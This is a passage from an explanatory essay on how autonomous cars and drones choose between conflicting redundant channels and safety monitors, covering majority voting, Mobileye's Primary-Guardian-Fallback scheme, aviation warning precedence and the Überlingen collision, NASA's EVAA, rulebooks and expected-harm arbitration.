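Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. Suppose the voter treats two trajectories as equal if they stay within half a metre of each other. One trajectory might pass a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare while another, 40 centimetres to the side, hits the cyclist. The voter would count them as two votes for the same plan. A tighter limit would separate them, but it would also separate many pairs of harmless trajectories and so cause more stops.

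Similarity can also be ambiguous. If three trajectories run side by side, 40 centimetres apart, the middle one matches both neighbours, but the outer two don't match each other. The voter then needs another rule to decide which trajectory to forward.

Averaging doesn't require the plans to match, but it can produce a plan that none of the channels would accept. Suppose a van has stopped ahead. The first channel plans to steer left around it, the second plans to steer right, and the third plans to brake. All three plans are safe, but the average of their positions leads straight towards the van, and the average speed may be too high to stop in time.

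Voting on each part of the manoeuvre separately is no better. Two of the three channels oppose steering left, two oppose steering right and two oppose braking. A majority therefore rejects each way of avoiding the van, although every channel plans to avoid it. This is an example of the discursive dilemma from judgment aggregation, the study of how groups can combine their members' answers to connected questions. Majority votes on separate questions can produce a contradictory position, even if each voter's position is consistent.

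Drago and colleagues built a mathematical model of an automated car on a motorway to estimate how much disagreement between healthy channels matters. They compared voting with three designs in which a checker monitors the main driving system and a fallback can take over. In all four designs, complex components failed on average once in 100,000 hours. The stored stop manoeuvre worked 85% of the time in the main comparison. They also varied how often three working channels would fail to produce a majority in the voting design.

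When this happened at most once in 100,000 hours, voting kept the car running longer than any other design. When it happened once in 10,000 hours, voting gave the shortest running time and the lowest safety over the periods studied. The car made more emergency stops, some of which failed.

Once in 10,000 hours is still very rare. The three driving systems that Fu and colleagues compared were not designed to work together, but their disagreements at a single crossroads suggest that voting on whole trajectories could fail far more often than the model assumes. But in the model one failed vote ends the car's operation permanently, while a real car might find a majority a tenth of a second later. The model is good evidence that voting is sensitive to harmless disagreement, but it can't be used to predict how a particular car would perform, especially since its parameters are preliminary estimates.

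If two channels fail and produce the same unsafe output, they outvote the healthy one. Drago and colleagues call this a "bad majority". If two channels stop producing output, the voter follows the third without any check. This keeps the car moving, but a fault in the third channel then leads directly to a dangerous action.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by having the system vote earlier, on what the sensors have detected. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses a voter to compare the outputs of several AI perception models, and adds a separate perception path without AI as a fallback. A pedestrian is either ahead or not, so votes on detections are easier to compare than votes on how to drive. But the voter still has to match detections of the same object, which can be difficult if the models place it in slightly different positions.

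### Primary, Guardian, Fallback

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has proposed a way to keep the benefit of a majority without comparing trajectories. In its account of a 2024 lecture by its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the company points out that a majority of three is well defined only for yes-or-no decisions. If one system suggests turning left, another turning right and the third going straight, there is no majority. There may also be no majority on the shape of the lane, because systems can describe it in many slightly different ways.

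Mobileye's alternative, called Primary, Guardian, Fallback, gives each of the three systems a different job:

- The primary is a complete driving system that proposes a trajectory.
- The guardian checks whether the primary's trajectory is safe and feasible, but does not propose one.
- The fallback is another complete driving system with a trajectory of its own.

If the guardian accepts the primary's trajectory, the car follows it. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows the fallback's trajectory.

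For a yes-or-no decision, the primary-guardian-fallback design gives the same result as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the system must decide whether to brake, with the camera as the primary, the radar as the guardian and the lidar as the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, they form a majority. If they disagree, the lidar must agree with one of them because there are only two possible answers, so following the lidar means following the majority.

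The scheme also works for trajectories. Call the primary or the fallback right if its trajectory is safe, and call the guardian right if it accepts a safe trajectory from the primary or rejects a dangerous one. There are eight combinations:

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Guardian accepts; car follows primary | Safe |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Guardian accepts; car follows primary | Safe |
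| Right | Wrong | Right | Guardian rejects; car follows fallback | Safe |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Guardian rejects; car follows fallback | Safe |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Guardian rejects; car follows fallback | **Dangerous** |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Guardian rejects; car follows fallback | **Dangerous** |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Guardian accepts; car follows primary | **Dangerous** |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Guardian accepts; car follows primary | **Dangerous** |

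The car is in danger only when at least two of the three are wrong, exactly as with a majority vote. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, each of the three rows with exactly two errors has a probability of p²(1 − p), and the row with three errors has a probability of p³. The total chance of a dangerous result is therefore

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If each part is wrong 1% of the time, the scheme fails about 0.03% of the time, or once in roughly 3,400 decisions.

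Unlike a voter, the arbiter does not need to check whether two trajectories match. If the primary's trajectory goes left around the van, the fallback's goes right, and the guardian accepts the primary's, the car goes left. With inexact voting, these trajectories would not match, and the car might stop even though both were safe.

The formula uses one error rate for the guardian, but misses are more dangerous than false alarms. A miss always leaves the car following a dangerous plan, while a false alarm is dangerous only if the fallback that replaces the primary's safe plan is wrong. Suppose the guardian has the earlier error rates of 1% for false alarms and 5% for misses, and the primary and fallback are each wrong 1% of the time. The chance of a dangerous result is then about 0.07%, mostly from the guardian's misses. If the fallback were wrong 10% of the time, the total would rise to about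 0.24%, and false alarms would account for two-fifths of it. Designers can therefore make the guardian more sensitive if they have a good fallback.

Primary, Guardian, Fallback resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the fallback is a second complete driving system. This means it can drive better than a simple controller, but it is also much harder to prove safe. The basic scheme does not check the fallback's trajectory. The safety argument therefore depends on two errors being unlikely to occur at once, which holds only if the errors are largely independent.

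Mobileye tries to achieve this in perception by building one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. It describes the chance of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' miss rates, so two miss rates of 5% would give 0.25%. This calculation applies only if the car reacts whenever either subsystem detects the object. That is the veto rule, which causes more false alarms, so the figure is not the error rate of a majority vote.

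Mobileye's account of the lecture explains the logic of the scheme but gives no measured error rates for the three parts. A low failure rate alone would not meet the company's own safety standard. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a self-driving system must fail no more often than human drivers and must also eliminate unreasonable risks. An average failure rate is little help in judging whether a careful driver would easily have avoided the remaining failures.

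### Votes on different questions

In the example of three plans and three monitors, each plan passes two monitors and fails one. A rule that accepts any plan with at least two passes therefore accepts all three, and the arbiter picks the one it ranks highest, "Continue". The car drives on towards the place where the radar monitor reports an object.

If the object is a ghost, the car avoids the needless hard stop that the veto rule would have caused. If it is real, the car hits it unless a later check prevents the collision.

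The majority for "Continue" is also misleading. The camera monitor detected no object and the radar monitor detected one, so the vote on whether there is an object ahead is tied. The road-rule monitor broke the tie, but it does not check for objects. Its pass means only that driving on would break no traffic rule, whether or not there is an object in the road.

Adding monitors can make this worse. Suppose the designers add one monitor for the speed limit and another for the correct use of indicators, and both pass "Continue". Suppose the camera monitor also detects the object. The only two monitors that check for collisions then fail the plan, but the other three pass it, so the car continues and hits the object.

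The jury theorem does not support such a vote because it applies only when voters answer the same question and that question has a right answer. Some driving decisions have no right answer. Mobileye points out that two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, but may reasonably disagree on whether to yield to another car at an intersection. A vote among systems that weigh safety and progress differently would show which preference is more common among them, not which choice is correct.

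A sensible repair is to count votes on each question separately and accept a plan only if it passes every vote. In the example, the designers could add a lidar collision monitor, so that three monitors check for collisions and one checks the road rules. If the lidar monitor finds no object ahead, "Continue" wins the collision vote by two to one. It also passes on the rules, so the car can drive on.

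Even then, the designers have to decide how finely to divide the questions the monitors vote on. Suppose the three collision monitors check a plan to slow down, which is safe only if the car can stop before any object ahead and no car is too close behind. The camera monitor reports only that a car is too close behind, the radar monitor reports only that the car can't stop before an object ahead, and the lidar monitor reports neither danger. The plan fails by two to one if the arbiter counts overall verdicts, but passes by two to one on both dangers if the arbiter counts the votes on each separately.

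Counting overall verdicts is at least as cautious as counting votes on each danger separately. If a majority of monitors find a plan free of every danger, the same majority clears it of each one, so any plan that passes the overall count also passes the separate counts. But the separate counts use more information, because they can show that each danger was reported by only one monitor. Choosing between the two methods again requires weighing false alarms against misses.

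Suppose the lidar monitor confirms both dangers, the object ahead and the car close behind, and shows that the other lane is free. "Continue" and "Slow down" each lose the collision vote two to one. "Change lane" wins it three to none, but would break the rules by crossing the solid line. The arbiter has no acceptable plan left, so the car makes a hard stop with another car close behind it. The extra monitor has settled the factual disagreements, but a vote about what is on the road can't determine whether the car may cross the line to avoid a crash.

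## Some hazards outrank others

Designers can rank hazards by seriousness before a car goes on the road. When monitors that guard against different hazards disagree, the arbiter follows the one that guards against the more serious hazard. For example, if a crash ranks above crossing a solid line, the car may cross the line to avoid a crash.

A ranking is most useful when every plan breaks some requirement. The veto rule then leaves only the fallback, but a ranking still lets the arbiter choose a plan by determining which requirement to give up first. Designers also have to write the ranking down, so a regulator can work out what the vehicle would do in a given conflict and object before anyone is hurt. A neural network that learned its priorities from driving data may also rank them, but not in a form a regulator can read.

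### Warnings in an airliner

Airline pilots already work with such a ranking. A collision avoidance system, usually a version of TCAS, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If another aircraft becomes a threat, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". A separate system calls out "Pull Up" when the aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground. Other systems warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. Air traffic controllers also give instructions by radio.

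The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advises crews on what to do when these conflict. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives this order of precedence:

1. a stall warning, a wind-shear warning or a terrain "Pull Up"
2. a resolution advisory
3. instructions from air traffic control, and rules such as right of way

Software enforces the top of the order by blocking the collision avoidance system's resolution advisories while any warning in the first group is active and for 10 seconds afterwards. The crew apply the rest of the order themselves.

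Near the ground, the designers prevented the conflict rather than ranking the hazards. The system never advises a faster descent below 1,450 feet or any descent below 1,100 feet, and it issues no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. Each limit has a margin of 100 feet either way so that the system doesn't switch rapidly on and off. The drawback is that a crew close to landing may get a warning about nearby traffic but no instruction for avoiding it.

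### The collision over Überlingen

When two aircraft meet, both crews need to use the same order. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs what happened:

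- 43 seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
- About 35 seconds before, as the Tupolev started down, TCAS advised its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's captain followed the advisory.
- The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- 29 seconds before, the controller repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew acknowledged it and kept descending.
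- 8 seconds before, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. They were still descending when the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people died.

Each crew obeyed an authority, but they ranked TCAS and the controller differently. The Boeing's operator had based its training on an FAA circular that the BFU judged clear and unambiguous. The Tupolev's flight manual described visual lookout and obeying controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, but also instructed pilots to follow its advisories. International rules allowed pilots to use their best judgement.

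The BFU listed these inconsistent rules among the systemic causes of the accident. It also blamed the staffing in Zurich, where one controller was handling all the traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians had switched his radar to a mode without visual conflict warnings, and his main telephone system was down. If those safeguards had been working, he would probably have separated the aircraft before TCAS became involved.

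The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their cruising level. If the Boeing's crew had also put the controller first, they would have stayed level because he had not told them to descend, and the Tupolev would probably have passed underneath. If the Tupolev's crew had put TCAS first, they would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Either order would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had used it.

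There are still good reasons to rank TCAS above the controller. TCAS coordinates its advisories so that the two aircraft move apart. The FAA notes that a controller may have older altitude data and doesn't know about an advisory unless a crew reports it. The Boeing's crew reported theirs, but the controller missed the message because another aircraft was calling him on a different frequency.

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. After the report, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, took the same position. It said that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as not hitting the ground, according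 to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The FAA currently sets the same priorities.

### NASA's Moral Compass

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to decide which hazard takes priority, so the priorities have to be built into its software. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) does this with separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and other hazards. EVAA grew out of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, and its developers contributed to the ASTM standard on run-time assurance.

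Mark Skoog, who led the work, said in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single monitor covering every hazard would be so complex that it would be as hard to certify as an AI system. The engineers therefore give each monitor one job, a principle Skoog had presented earlier in *Trustworthy Autonomy*. Hook and Skoog point out in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that with several monitors, the switch needs several positions and a measure of consequence to choose between them.

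EVAA makes the choice as follows:

1. Each monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to cross its safety boundary, for example by coming too close to the ground.
2. If so, the monitor calculates the consequence of not being given control. It uses a shared set of "rules of behavior", which contains the weight of each kind of harm.
3. It sends the consequence and the manoeuvre it wants to a central function called the Moral Compass.
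4. The Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence.
5. Once the danger has passed, control returns to the mission software.

NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* describes software that puts human safety first, preventing property damage second, and completing the mission third. EVAA may therefore let a drone be damaged or destroyed to keep it away from a piloted aircraft.

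The order of hazards for a drone can be the reverse of the order for an airliner. Skoog's slides, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, label an air collision "loss of life" and a collision with the ground "loss of property". That makes sense for a drone with nobody on board, as long as nobody is underneath it. In an airliner, hitting the ground would kill everyone on board, and terrain warnings outrank traffic advisories.

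So no single order suits every vehicle. EVAA's developers leave the weights adjustable so that a regulator can set them for a particular aircraft or place. Aviation Week suggests that a drone might load a city's noise and privacy rules as it enters the city's airspace. The Moral Compass itself would not change, because it only picks the highest number.

However, when only one monitor has control at a time, it may avoid one hazard by steering into another. Suppose a drone can avoid another aircraft by climbing or by turning left, but there is a hill to the left. If the traffic monitor outranks the terrain monitor and chooses the left turn, the drone hits the hill, even though climbing would have avoided both. Skoog's diagram of the second version of EVAA includes a list of non-viable manoeuvres ordered by consequence. This list could solve the problem if the monitor in control has to avoid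 the listed manoeuvres wherever it can.

### Flights with conflicting monitors

NASA began flying the first version on a small drone in May 2017 to find out how several monitors would interact if the engineers did not integrate them. The drone followed a route near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. Control passed among the software following the route, the monitor enforcing the airspace boundary and the monitor preventing a collision with the ground.

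Skoog presents the flights as a demonstration of conflict resolution, but he does not report the number of runs or any failures, or compare the mechanism with another selection rule. The flights are evidence that the mechanism can work on a real aircraft, but they do not establish that it works reliably. Hook and Skoog do not list avoiding other aircraft among the first version's functions, so the flights probably did not test the hardest choice in the ranking, between a drone and people in another aircraft.

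The second version added a monitor for other aircraft, but NASA says the pandemic kept the team from completing its flight tests, and the engineers tested the software extensively in simulators instead. The project's report, *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity*, states that EVAA could resolve priority conflicts between several hazards. The terrain monitor has a stronger record, since NASA credits the F-16 system with saving ten pilots. But that system only has to decide when to overrule the pilot, so its success is not evidence that the ranking works.

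Skoog now leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which is developing a similar layer with the defence company Shield AI. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) gives the company's own account of three flights that year. In June, a terrain monitor on a Cessna 170 issued correct "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain. In August, Shield AI's autonomy software steered a remote-controlled aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened. In November, the team combined the terrain monitor with one that keeps a safe distance from other aircraft.

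The November flights included a scenario with traffic to the right and terrain in the way. The aircraft avoided both by turning left and climbing. Because this manoeuvre satisfied both monitors, the system didn't have to override either one. A test of the ranking would need a situation with no such manoeuvre. Shield AI planned to offer the system to customers by mid-2026 and to add last-moment avoidance of other aircraft.

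### Rulebooks

A driving system can use a ranking to compare whole plans instead of choosing which monitor takes control. At the self-driving car company nuTonomy, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a formal way to do this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They define a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation.

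The scores matter because a car may have to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to people, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will still slow down. No outcome is ruled out completely, so the car can choose the least bad option even when all of them are terrible.

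A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. If the order is complete, the car chooses between plans lexicographically. It compares two plans on the top rule and picks the one with the lower score. If they tie, it compares them on the next rule, and so on.

The order can also be partial, leaving some rules unranked against each other. Write r(x) for the score of plan x on rule r. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if

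for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule s with s(x) < s(y).

Plan x ranks at least as high as plan y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on a more important rule. If neither plan meets this condition against the other, the rulebook does not rank them.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching an obstacle, which it can pass on three different paths:

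| Plan | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind it | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: pass outside the lane | No | Yes | No |
| d: pass further outside the lane | No | Yes | No |

The rulebook treats being blocked as the most serious problem and a longer path as the least. Leaving the lane and passing too close to the obstacle fall in between, and neither outranks the other. Plan a is therefore the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. Plans b and c can't be ranked against each other, because b passes too close to the obstacle and c leaves the lane. Plan b becomes the best if the designers add that staying in the lane matters more than clearance, and c becomes the best if they add the reverse.

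A regulator could fix only the priorities that matter to the public and leave the others to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the public priorities after public debate. Developers would then complete the order of priorities, since the car has to follow one plan.

The researchers also prove that designers can add a rule at the very bottom, rank two unordered rules, or merge rules of equal rank, for example into a weighted sum, without reversing any strict preference the rulebook already contains. This is an advantage over the veto rule, under which any new monitor can reject plans that were previously acceptable. The guarantee doesn't cover rules added higher up, which is where a rule about a newly recognised danger to life would almost certainly go.

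The proof concerns the consistency of the order, not the safety of a car that uses it. The researchers treat the planner as a black box and assume it can score each plan correctly, but in practice the scores come from monitors and predictions that may be wrong.

### The ranking in the example

Censi and colleagues discuss a scenario that is almost the same as the example of three plans and three monitors. A car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle but can steer around it by crossing a double solid line. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above staying on its side of the line, so the car crosses.

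To apply this ranking to the example, give each plan a collision score of 1 if either collision monitor fails it and 0 otherwise. Do the same for the road rules:

| Plan | Collision score | Road-rule score |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 0 |
| Change lane | 0 | 1 |
| Slow down | 1 | 0 |

"Change lane" has the lowest collision score, so the arbiter chooses it without using the second column. The car avoids both the object that the radar monitor reported and the trailing car that the camera monitor reported. If both reports are false alarms, the only harm is that the car has needlessly crossed a solid line into an empty lane.

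This result depends on counting a single collision alarm as a collision. If the designers counted a collision only when both collision monitors raised an alarm, all three plans would score 0 in the first column. The road rules would then eliminate "Change lane", and the car would continue towards the possible object. The ranking resolves conflicts between requirements, but the designers still need another way to resolve conflicting evidence from the camera and radar.

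### Doubtful alarms at the top of the ranking

The requirement overridden in the example is minor, but a strict ranking also overrides requirements that prevent grave harm. Suppose a drone ranks avoiding aircraft above avoiding terrain. Its traffic monitor reports an aircraft that is probably a false detection, and its terrain monitor reports a hill that is certainly there. If no manoeuvre avoids both, the drone flies into the hill. If the aircraft is real in only 1 such case in 1,000, the operator loses 999 drones to false alarms for each real conflict. Some of those drones may also hit people.

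A ranking of hazards can also override the severity of a harm. In another scenario, Censi and colleagues rank collisions that would be the car's fault above collisions that others cause. The car then hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, which seems reasonable. But with this ranking, the car would also accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a light scrape that would be its own fault.

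The FAA accepts some unnecessary maneuvers by airliners. Resolution advisories are occasionally false, for example when the system identifies its own aircraft as a threat. Crews may not have time to check, so the FAA advises them to comply even with advisories that seem unnecessary. Following a false advisory does little harm when the response is a modest climb or descent and a terrain warning can still override it. Crews may also disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if they can clearly see the other aircraft and are sure of avoiding it. An autonomous system would need software to handle those exceptions.

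Strict rankings have a further problem when monitors return graded risks. Two calculated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the arbiter would hardly ever reach the second rule. Suppose one plan has a collision risk of 1.00 in a million and another 1.01 in a million. The arbiter would choose the first, even if it involves driving on the wrong side of the road for half a minute.

A natural repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the preferences go round in a circle. Suppose the arbiter ignores differences in collision risk of less than 0.1 percentage points and then prefers the plan that spends less time across a solid line:

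| Plan | Collision risk | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00% | 4 seconds |
| B | 0.08% | 2 seconds |
| C | 0.16% | 0 seconds |

B beats A because their risks count as equal and B spends less time across the line. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their risks differ by more than 0.1 points and A's is lower. No plan beats both of the others, so the arbiter's choice may depend on which pair it compares first.

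Fixed severity bands avoid the circle. If the lowest band runs from 0% to 0.1% and the next from 0.1% to 0.2%, A and B are in the first band and C is in the second, so the arbiter chooses B. But the arbiter then treats risks of 0.099% and 0.101% as different, and risks of 0.001% and 0.099% as the same. A little sensor noise can push a plan across the boundary and change the car's choice from one cycle to the next. Designers can add a margin around each boundary, as the designers of TCAS did with its altitude limits, but then the choice also depends on what the car was doing a moment ago.

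Confidence thresholds address the ghost aircraft more directly, because an alarm counts only if it is likely enough to be real. But a single threshold for all hazards doesn't work well. With a 10% threshold, the car would accept a 9% chance of killing a pedestrian rather than cross a solid line. The threshold has to be lower for more serious harms, and lower still if responding does little harm.

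EVAA appears to deal with doubtful alarms mostly before it ranks the hazards. Skoog's diagrams include integrity checks on the data and on the monitors themselves, and the F-16 system that the terrain monitor is derived from takes control only at the last possible moment. These measures remove many false alarms and keep the Moral Compass simple. But if a doubtful alarm gets through, the Moral Compass ranks it only by its consequence, so a weak warning about a death still outranks a near-certain loss of the aircraft.

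If the ranking itself has to account for doubt, it soon gets longer. With three hazards, designers have three pairs to put in order. If each hazard can also have low, medium or high confidence, there are nine combinations and 36 pairs. Some pairs are easy to order, such as a likely death and an unlikely one, but others are hard, such as a 5% chance of a death and a 90% chance of losing the vehicle. A regulator could still read the table, but would have to weigh how bad each outcome is against how likely it is to judge whether the order was sensible.

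## Comparing estimated risk across channels

An arbiter that compares risks multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a drone's traffic monitor reports an aircraft that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, while a hill is certainly in the way. A strict ranking that puts traffic first sends the drone into the hill whatever the odds. An arbiter that compares risks does so only if hitting the aircraft would be more than 1,000 times as bad as losing the drone. That is probably true for a cheap drone and a full airliner, so the two rules agree in that case, but they would almost certainly disagree if the odds were one in a billion.

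A fail verdict gives the arbiter no information about how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do or how soon it would arrive. The verdict is the same for a collision predicted half a second ahead and one predicted three seconds ahead, although only the later one leaves time for another sensor reading.

Hanselaar and colleagues also argue that when the arbiter rejects a plan, switching to a second complete channel can be safer than handing over to a simple fallback that can only brake. Many designs use such a fallback, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing isn't safe. A second complete channel can keep driving, and even if it has detected a ghost object, it can plan a way around it.

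### Expected harm in the example

Suppose the car in the example of three plans and three monitors has these estimates, with harm on an invented scale:

| Plan | Possible outcome | Probability | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Hits an object ahead | 0.10 | 100 | 10 |
| Change lane | Crosses the solid line | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow down | Car behind hits this one | 0.05 | 20 | **1** |
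| Fallback: hard stop | Car behind hits this one harder | 0.05 | 60 | 3 |

"Slow down" has the lowest expected harm, so the arbiter chooses it. In the same situation, the veto rule led to the hard stop, the majority to "Continue" and the ranking to "Change lane". By these figures, "Continue" has ten times the expected harm of "Slow down", although the other rules aren't designed to minimise expected harm. The calculation also estimates the harm of the hard stop, which the veto rule treated as acceptable without an estimate.

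Fairly small changes in the estimates can reverse the result:

- "Change lane" wins if the chance of a collision from behind rises above 10%, because 0.10 × 20 = 2. It also wins if the designers count crossing the line as less than 1.
- "Continue" wins if the chance of an object ahead falls below 1%, because 0.01 × 100 = 1.
- The hard stop can't beat "Slow down" as long as slowing down is enough to avoid the object. If the car would still hit a real object half the time, with a harm of 50, "Slow down" gains 0.10 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5 and ends up at 3.5. The hard stop is then better, but "Change lane" is better still.

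The system also has to estimate the probabilities, because the two collision monitors contradict each other. Suppose each monitor has the error rates from the voting example, failing 1% of safe plans and passing 5% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. If there is an object ahead, the chance that the radar monitor reports it and the camera monitor misses it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. If there is no object, the chance of the same two verdicts is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99%. This disagreement is therefore about 4.8 times as likely with an object ahead as without one.

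If about 1 in 44 comparable situations involves an object, this disagreement raises the probability that one is present to 10%. If only 1 in 1,000 does, the probability rises to 0.5%, and "Continue" becomes the best plan, provided the other figures stay the same. The monitors' verdicts are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on how common such objects are on that kind of road.

An arbiter that always chose the plan with the lowest estimated risk could also switch plans constantly. If the estimated chance of a collision from behind wavered between 9% and 11%, the car would alternate between slowing down and changing lane, perhaps ten times a second. A practical design therefore needs a rule for when a difference in risk justifies a switch.

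### Testing every trajectory in every world model

Daruma, the design by Fu and colleagues, estimates risk by cross-checking the channels. With three channels, the system has three trajectories and three world models. It tests each trajectory in each world model and calculates how the risk develops over the next few seconds, which gives nine risk curves. The risk may be a collision, leaving the road or losing control of the vehicle.

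Breaking a traffic rule can also count as a risk. Suppose one channel plans to stop and another plans to accelerate. If the first channel's output includes a red light, the accelerating trajectory gets a low safety score, even though a system that selected plans only for availability would choose it.

Fu and colleagues use the example of a child crossing the road to show why a vote isn't enough. Two of the three channels detect the child, but only one of them plans to stop. The other plans to drive on, and the third plans to drive on because it has missed the child. The plans to drive on would win a vote two to one, sending the car towards the child. In the cross-check, both of these trajectories lead to a collision in the world models of the two channels that detected the child. The cross-check also tests the stopping trajectory against a vehicle behind, which one channel has missed.

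Agreement between channels is still evidence. If several channels report an object in the same place, it is more likely to be there, and the system can raise its confidence if they continue to agree over several cycles.

A component called safety fusion then combines the risk curves with ordinary fault checks and the designers' preferences into one safety score per channel. The arbiter picks a safe channel, also considering comfort and efficiency. Fu and colleagues leave the scoring method open. Designers must still write much of the selection rule, which could use a decision tree, a weighted calculation or a score of zero or one.

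The Daruma paper also leaves tests of the cross-check to future work. Its crossroads experiment showed that different driving systems make different errors, which Daruma relies on, but did not show that Daruma would pick the right channel. The paper warns that a channel that performs poorly in many situations can make the whole system worse. Adding channels also requires more calculation, since three channels need nine risk curves and five would need 25.

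Disagreements can be useful even when the car can't resolve them. Terechko, Fu and colleagues explain that Daruma can record repeated disagreements about what type of object is ahead. If many cars in a fleet record the same disagreement, the manufacturer can retrain the neural network responsible.

### How the Safety Shell measures risk and urgency

The Safety Shell, whose four designers also worked on Daruma, provides a full set of formulas for such a cross-check. For each trajectory, world model and future moment, it calculates

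risk = Σ (probability of event × severity of event),

where the events may include collisions, loss of control, leaving the lane and breaking a rule. The probability of a collision comes from standard measures of danger, such as the time until the car would reach a slower object ahead. A curve converts each measure into a value between 0 and 1, and a further factor reduces it if the object may not exist. The severity rises with the speed at which the car and the object are closing.

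Hanselaar and colleagues call a risk unreasonable if it reaches their threshold of 0.25. Their severity scale for collisions with vehicles and pedestrians runs only from 1 to 2, so a collision that would almost certainly kill someone counts at most twice as much as a light bump. The harms in the example, by contrast, run from 2 to 100. In practice, their measure is closer to a graded collision alarm than to expected harm.

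The probabilities shouldn't be taken literally. If they were, a 10% chance of the worst collision would have a risk of 0.10 × 2 = 0.20, which the system would accept. Hanselaar and colleagues describe the probabilities as approximate and relative. They tuned the probabilities by hand together with the threshold, which represents the experimenter's sense of unreasonable risk.

The system measures urgency by the last safe intervention time, which is how much longer the car can follow a trajectory and still avoid all unreasonable risk with an emergency manoeuvre. The car in the Simplex example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. If its trajectory leads straight to an obstacle 65 metres away, it can drive another 40 metres before it has to brake, so its last safe intervention time is 2 seconds.

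In traffic, the system finds this time by replacing everything in the planned trajectory after a certain moment with emergency braking and checking the result in every world model. It tries different moments to find the latest one at which braking still keeps the risk below the threshold. The time is infinite if the planned trajectory never reaches the threshold, and zero if braking can no longer keep the risk below it.

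### When the arbiter switches channels

Designers give each channel a consideration time, which is longer for channels they prefer. The arbiter may switch to another channel for safety reasons once the current channel's last safe intervention time has fallen to the other channel's consideration time, so preferred channels become available earlier.

Hanselaar and colleagues suggest deriving the first estimate from comfortable braking. At 20 metres per second, a channel that brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared needs about 57 metres to stop, while emergency braking at 8 needs 25. The gentler channel must start 32 metres earlier, which takes 1.6 seconds to cover:

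consideration time = (1/v) × (v²/2a − v²/2a_max) = (1/20) × (57.1 − 25) ≈ 1.6 seconds,

where v is the speed, a is the channel's own braking and a_max is emergency braking. For a channel that brakes at 4.5, the result is about 1 second.

In each cycle, the arbiter applies three rules in order. The times below are the settings from the simulations:

1. If at least 2 seconds have passed since the last switch, the arbiter looks for channels that it prefers to the current one and that have a last safe intervention time of at least 1.9 seconds. If there are any, it selects the most preferred.
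2. If the first rule has not selected a channel, the arbiter looks for channels that meet the same 1.9-second requirement and have a consideration time at least as long as the current channel's last safe intervention time. If there are any, it selects the most preferred. This rule has no minimum interval between switches.
3. If neither rule has selected a channel, the arbiter keeps the current one as long as its last safe intervention time is more than 0.4 seconds. Otherwise it starts the emergency manoeuvre, following the path of the channel with the most time left.

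The 2-second interval prevents the car from switching back and forth for comfort but cannot delay a switch for safety. The consideration times must also be shorter than 1.9 seconds so that the second rule does not cause rapid switching between two safe channels.

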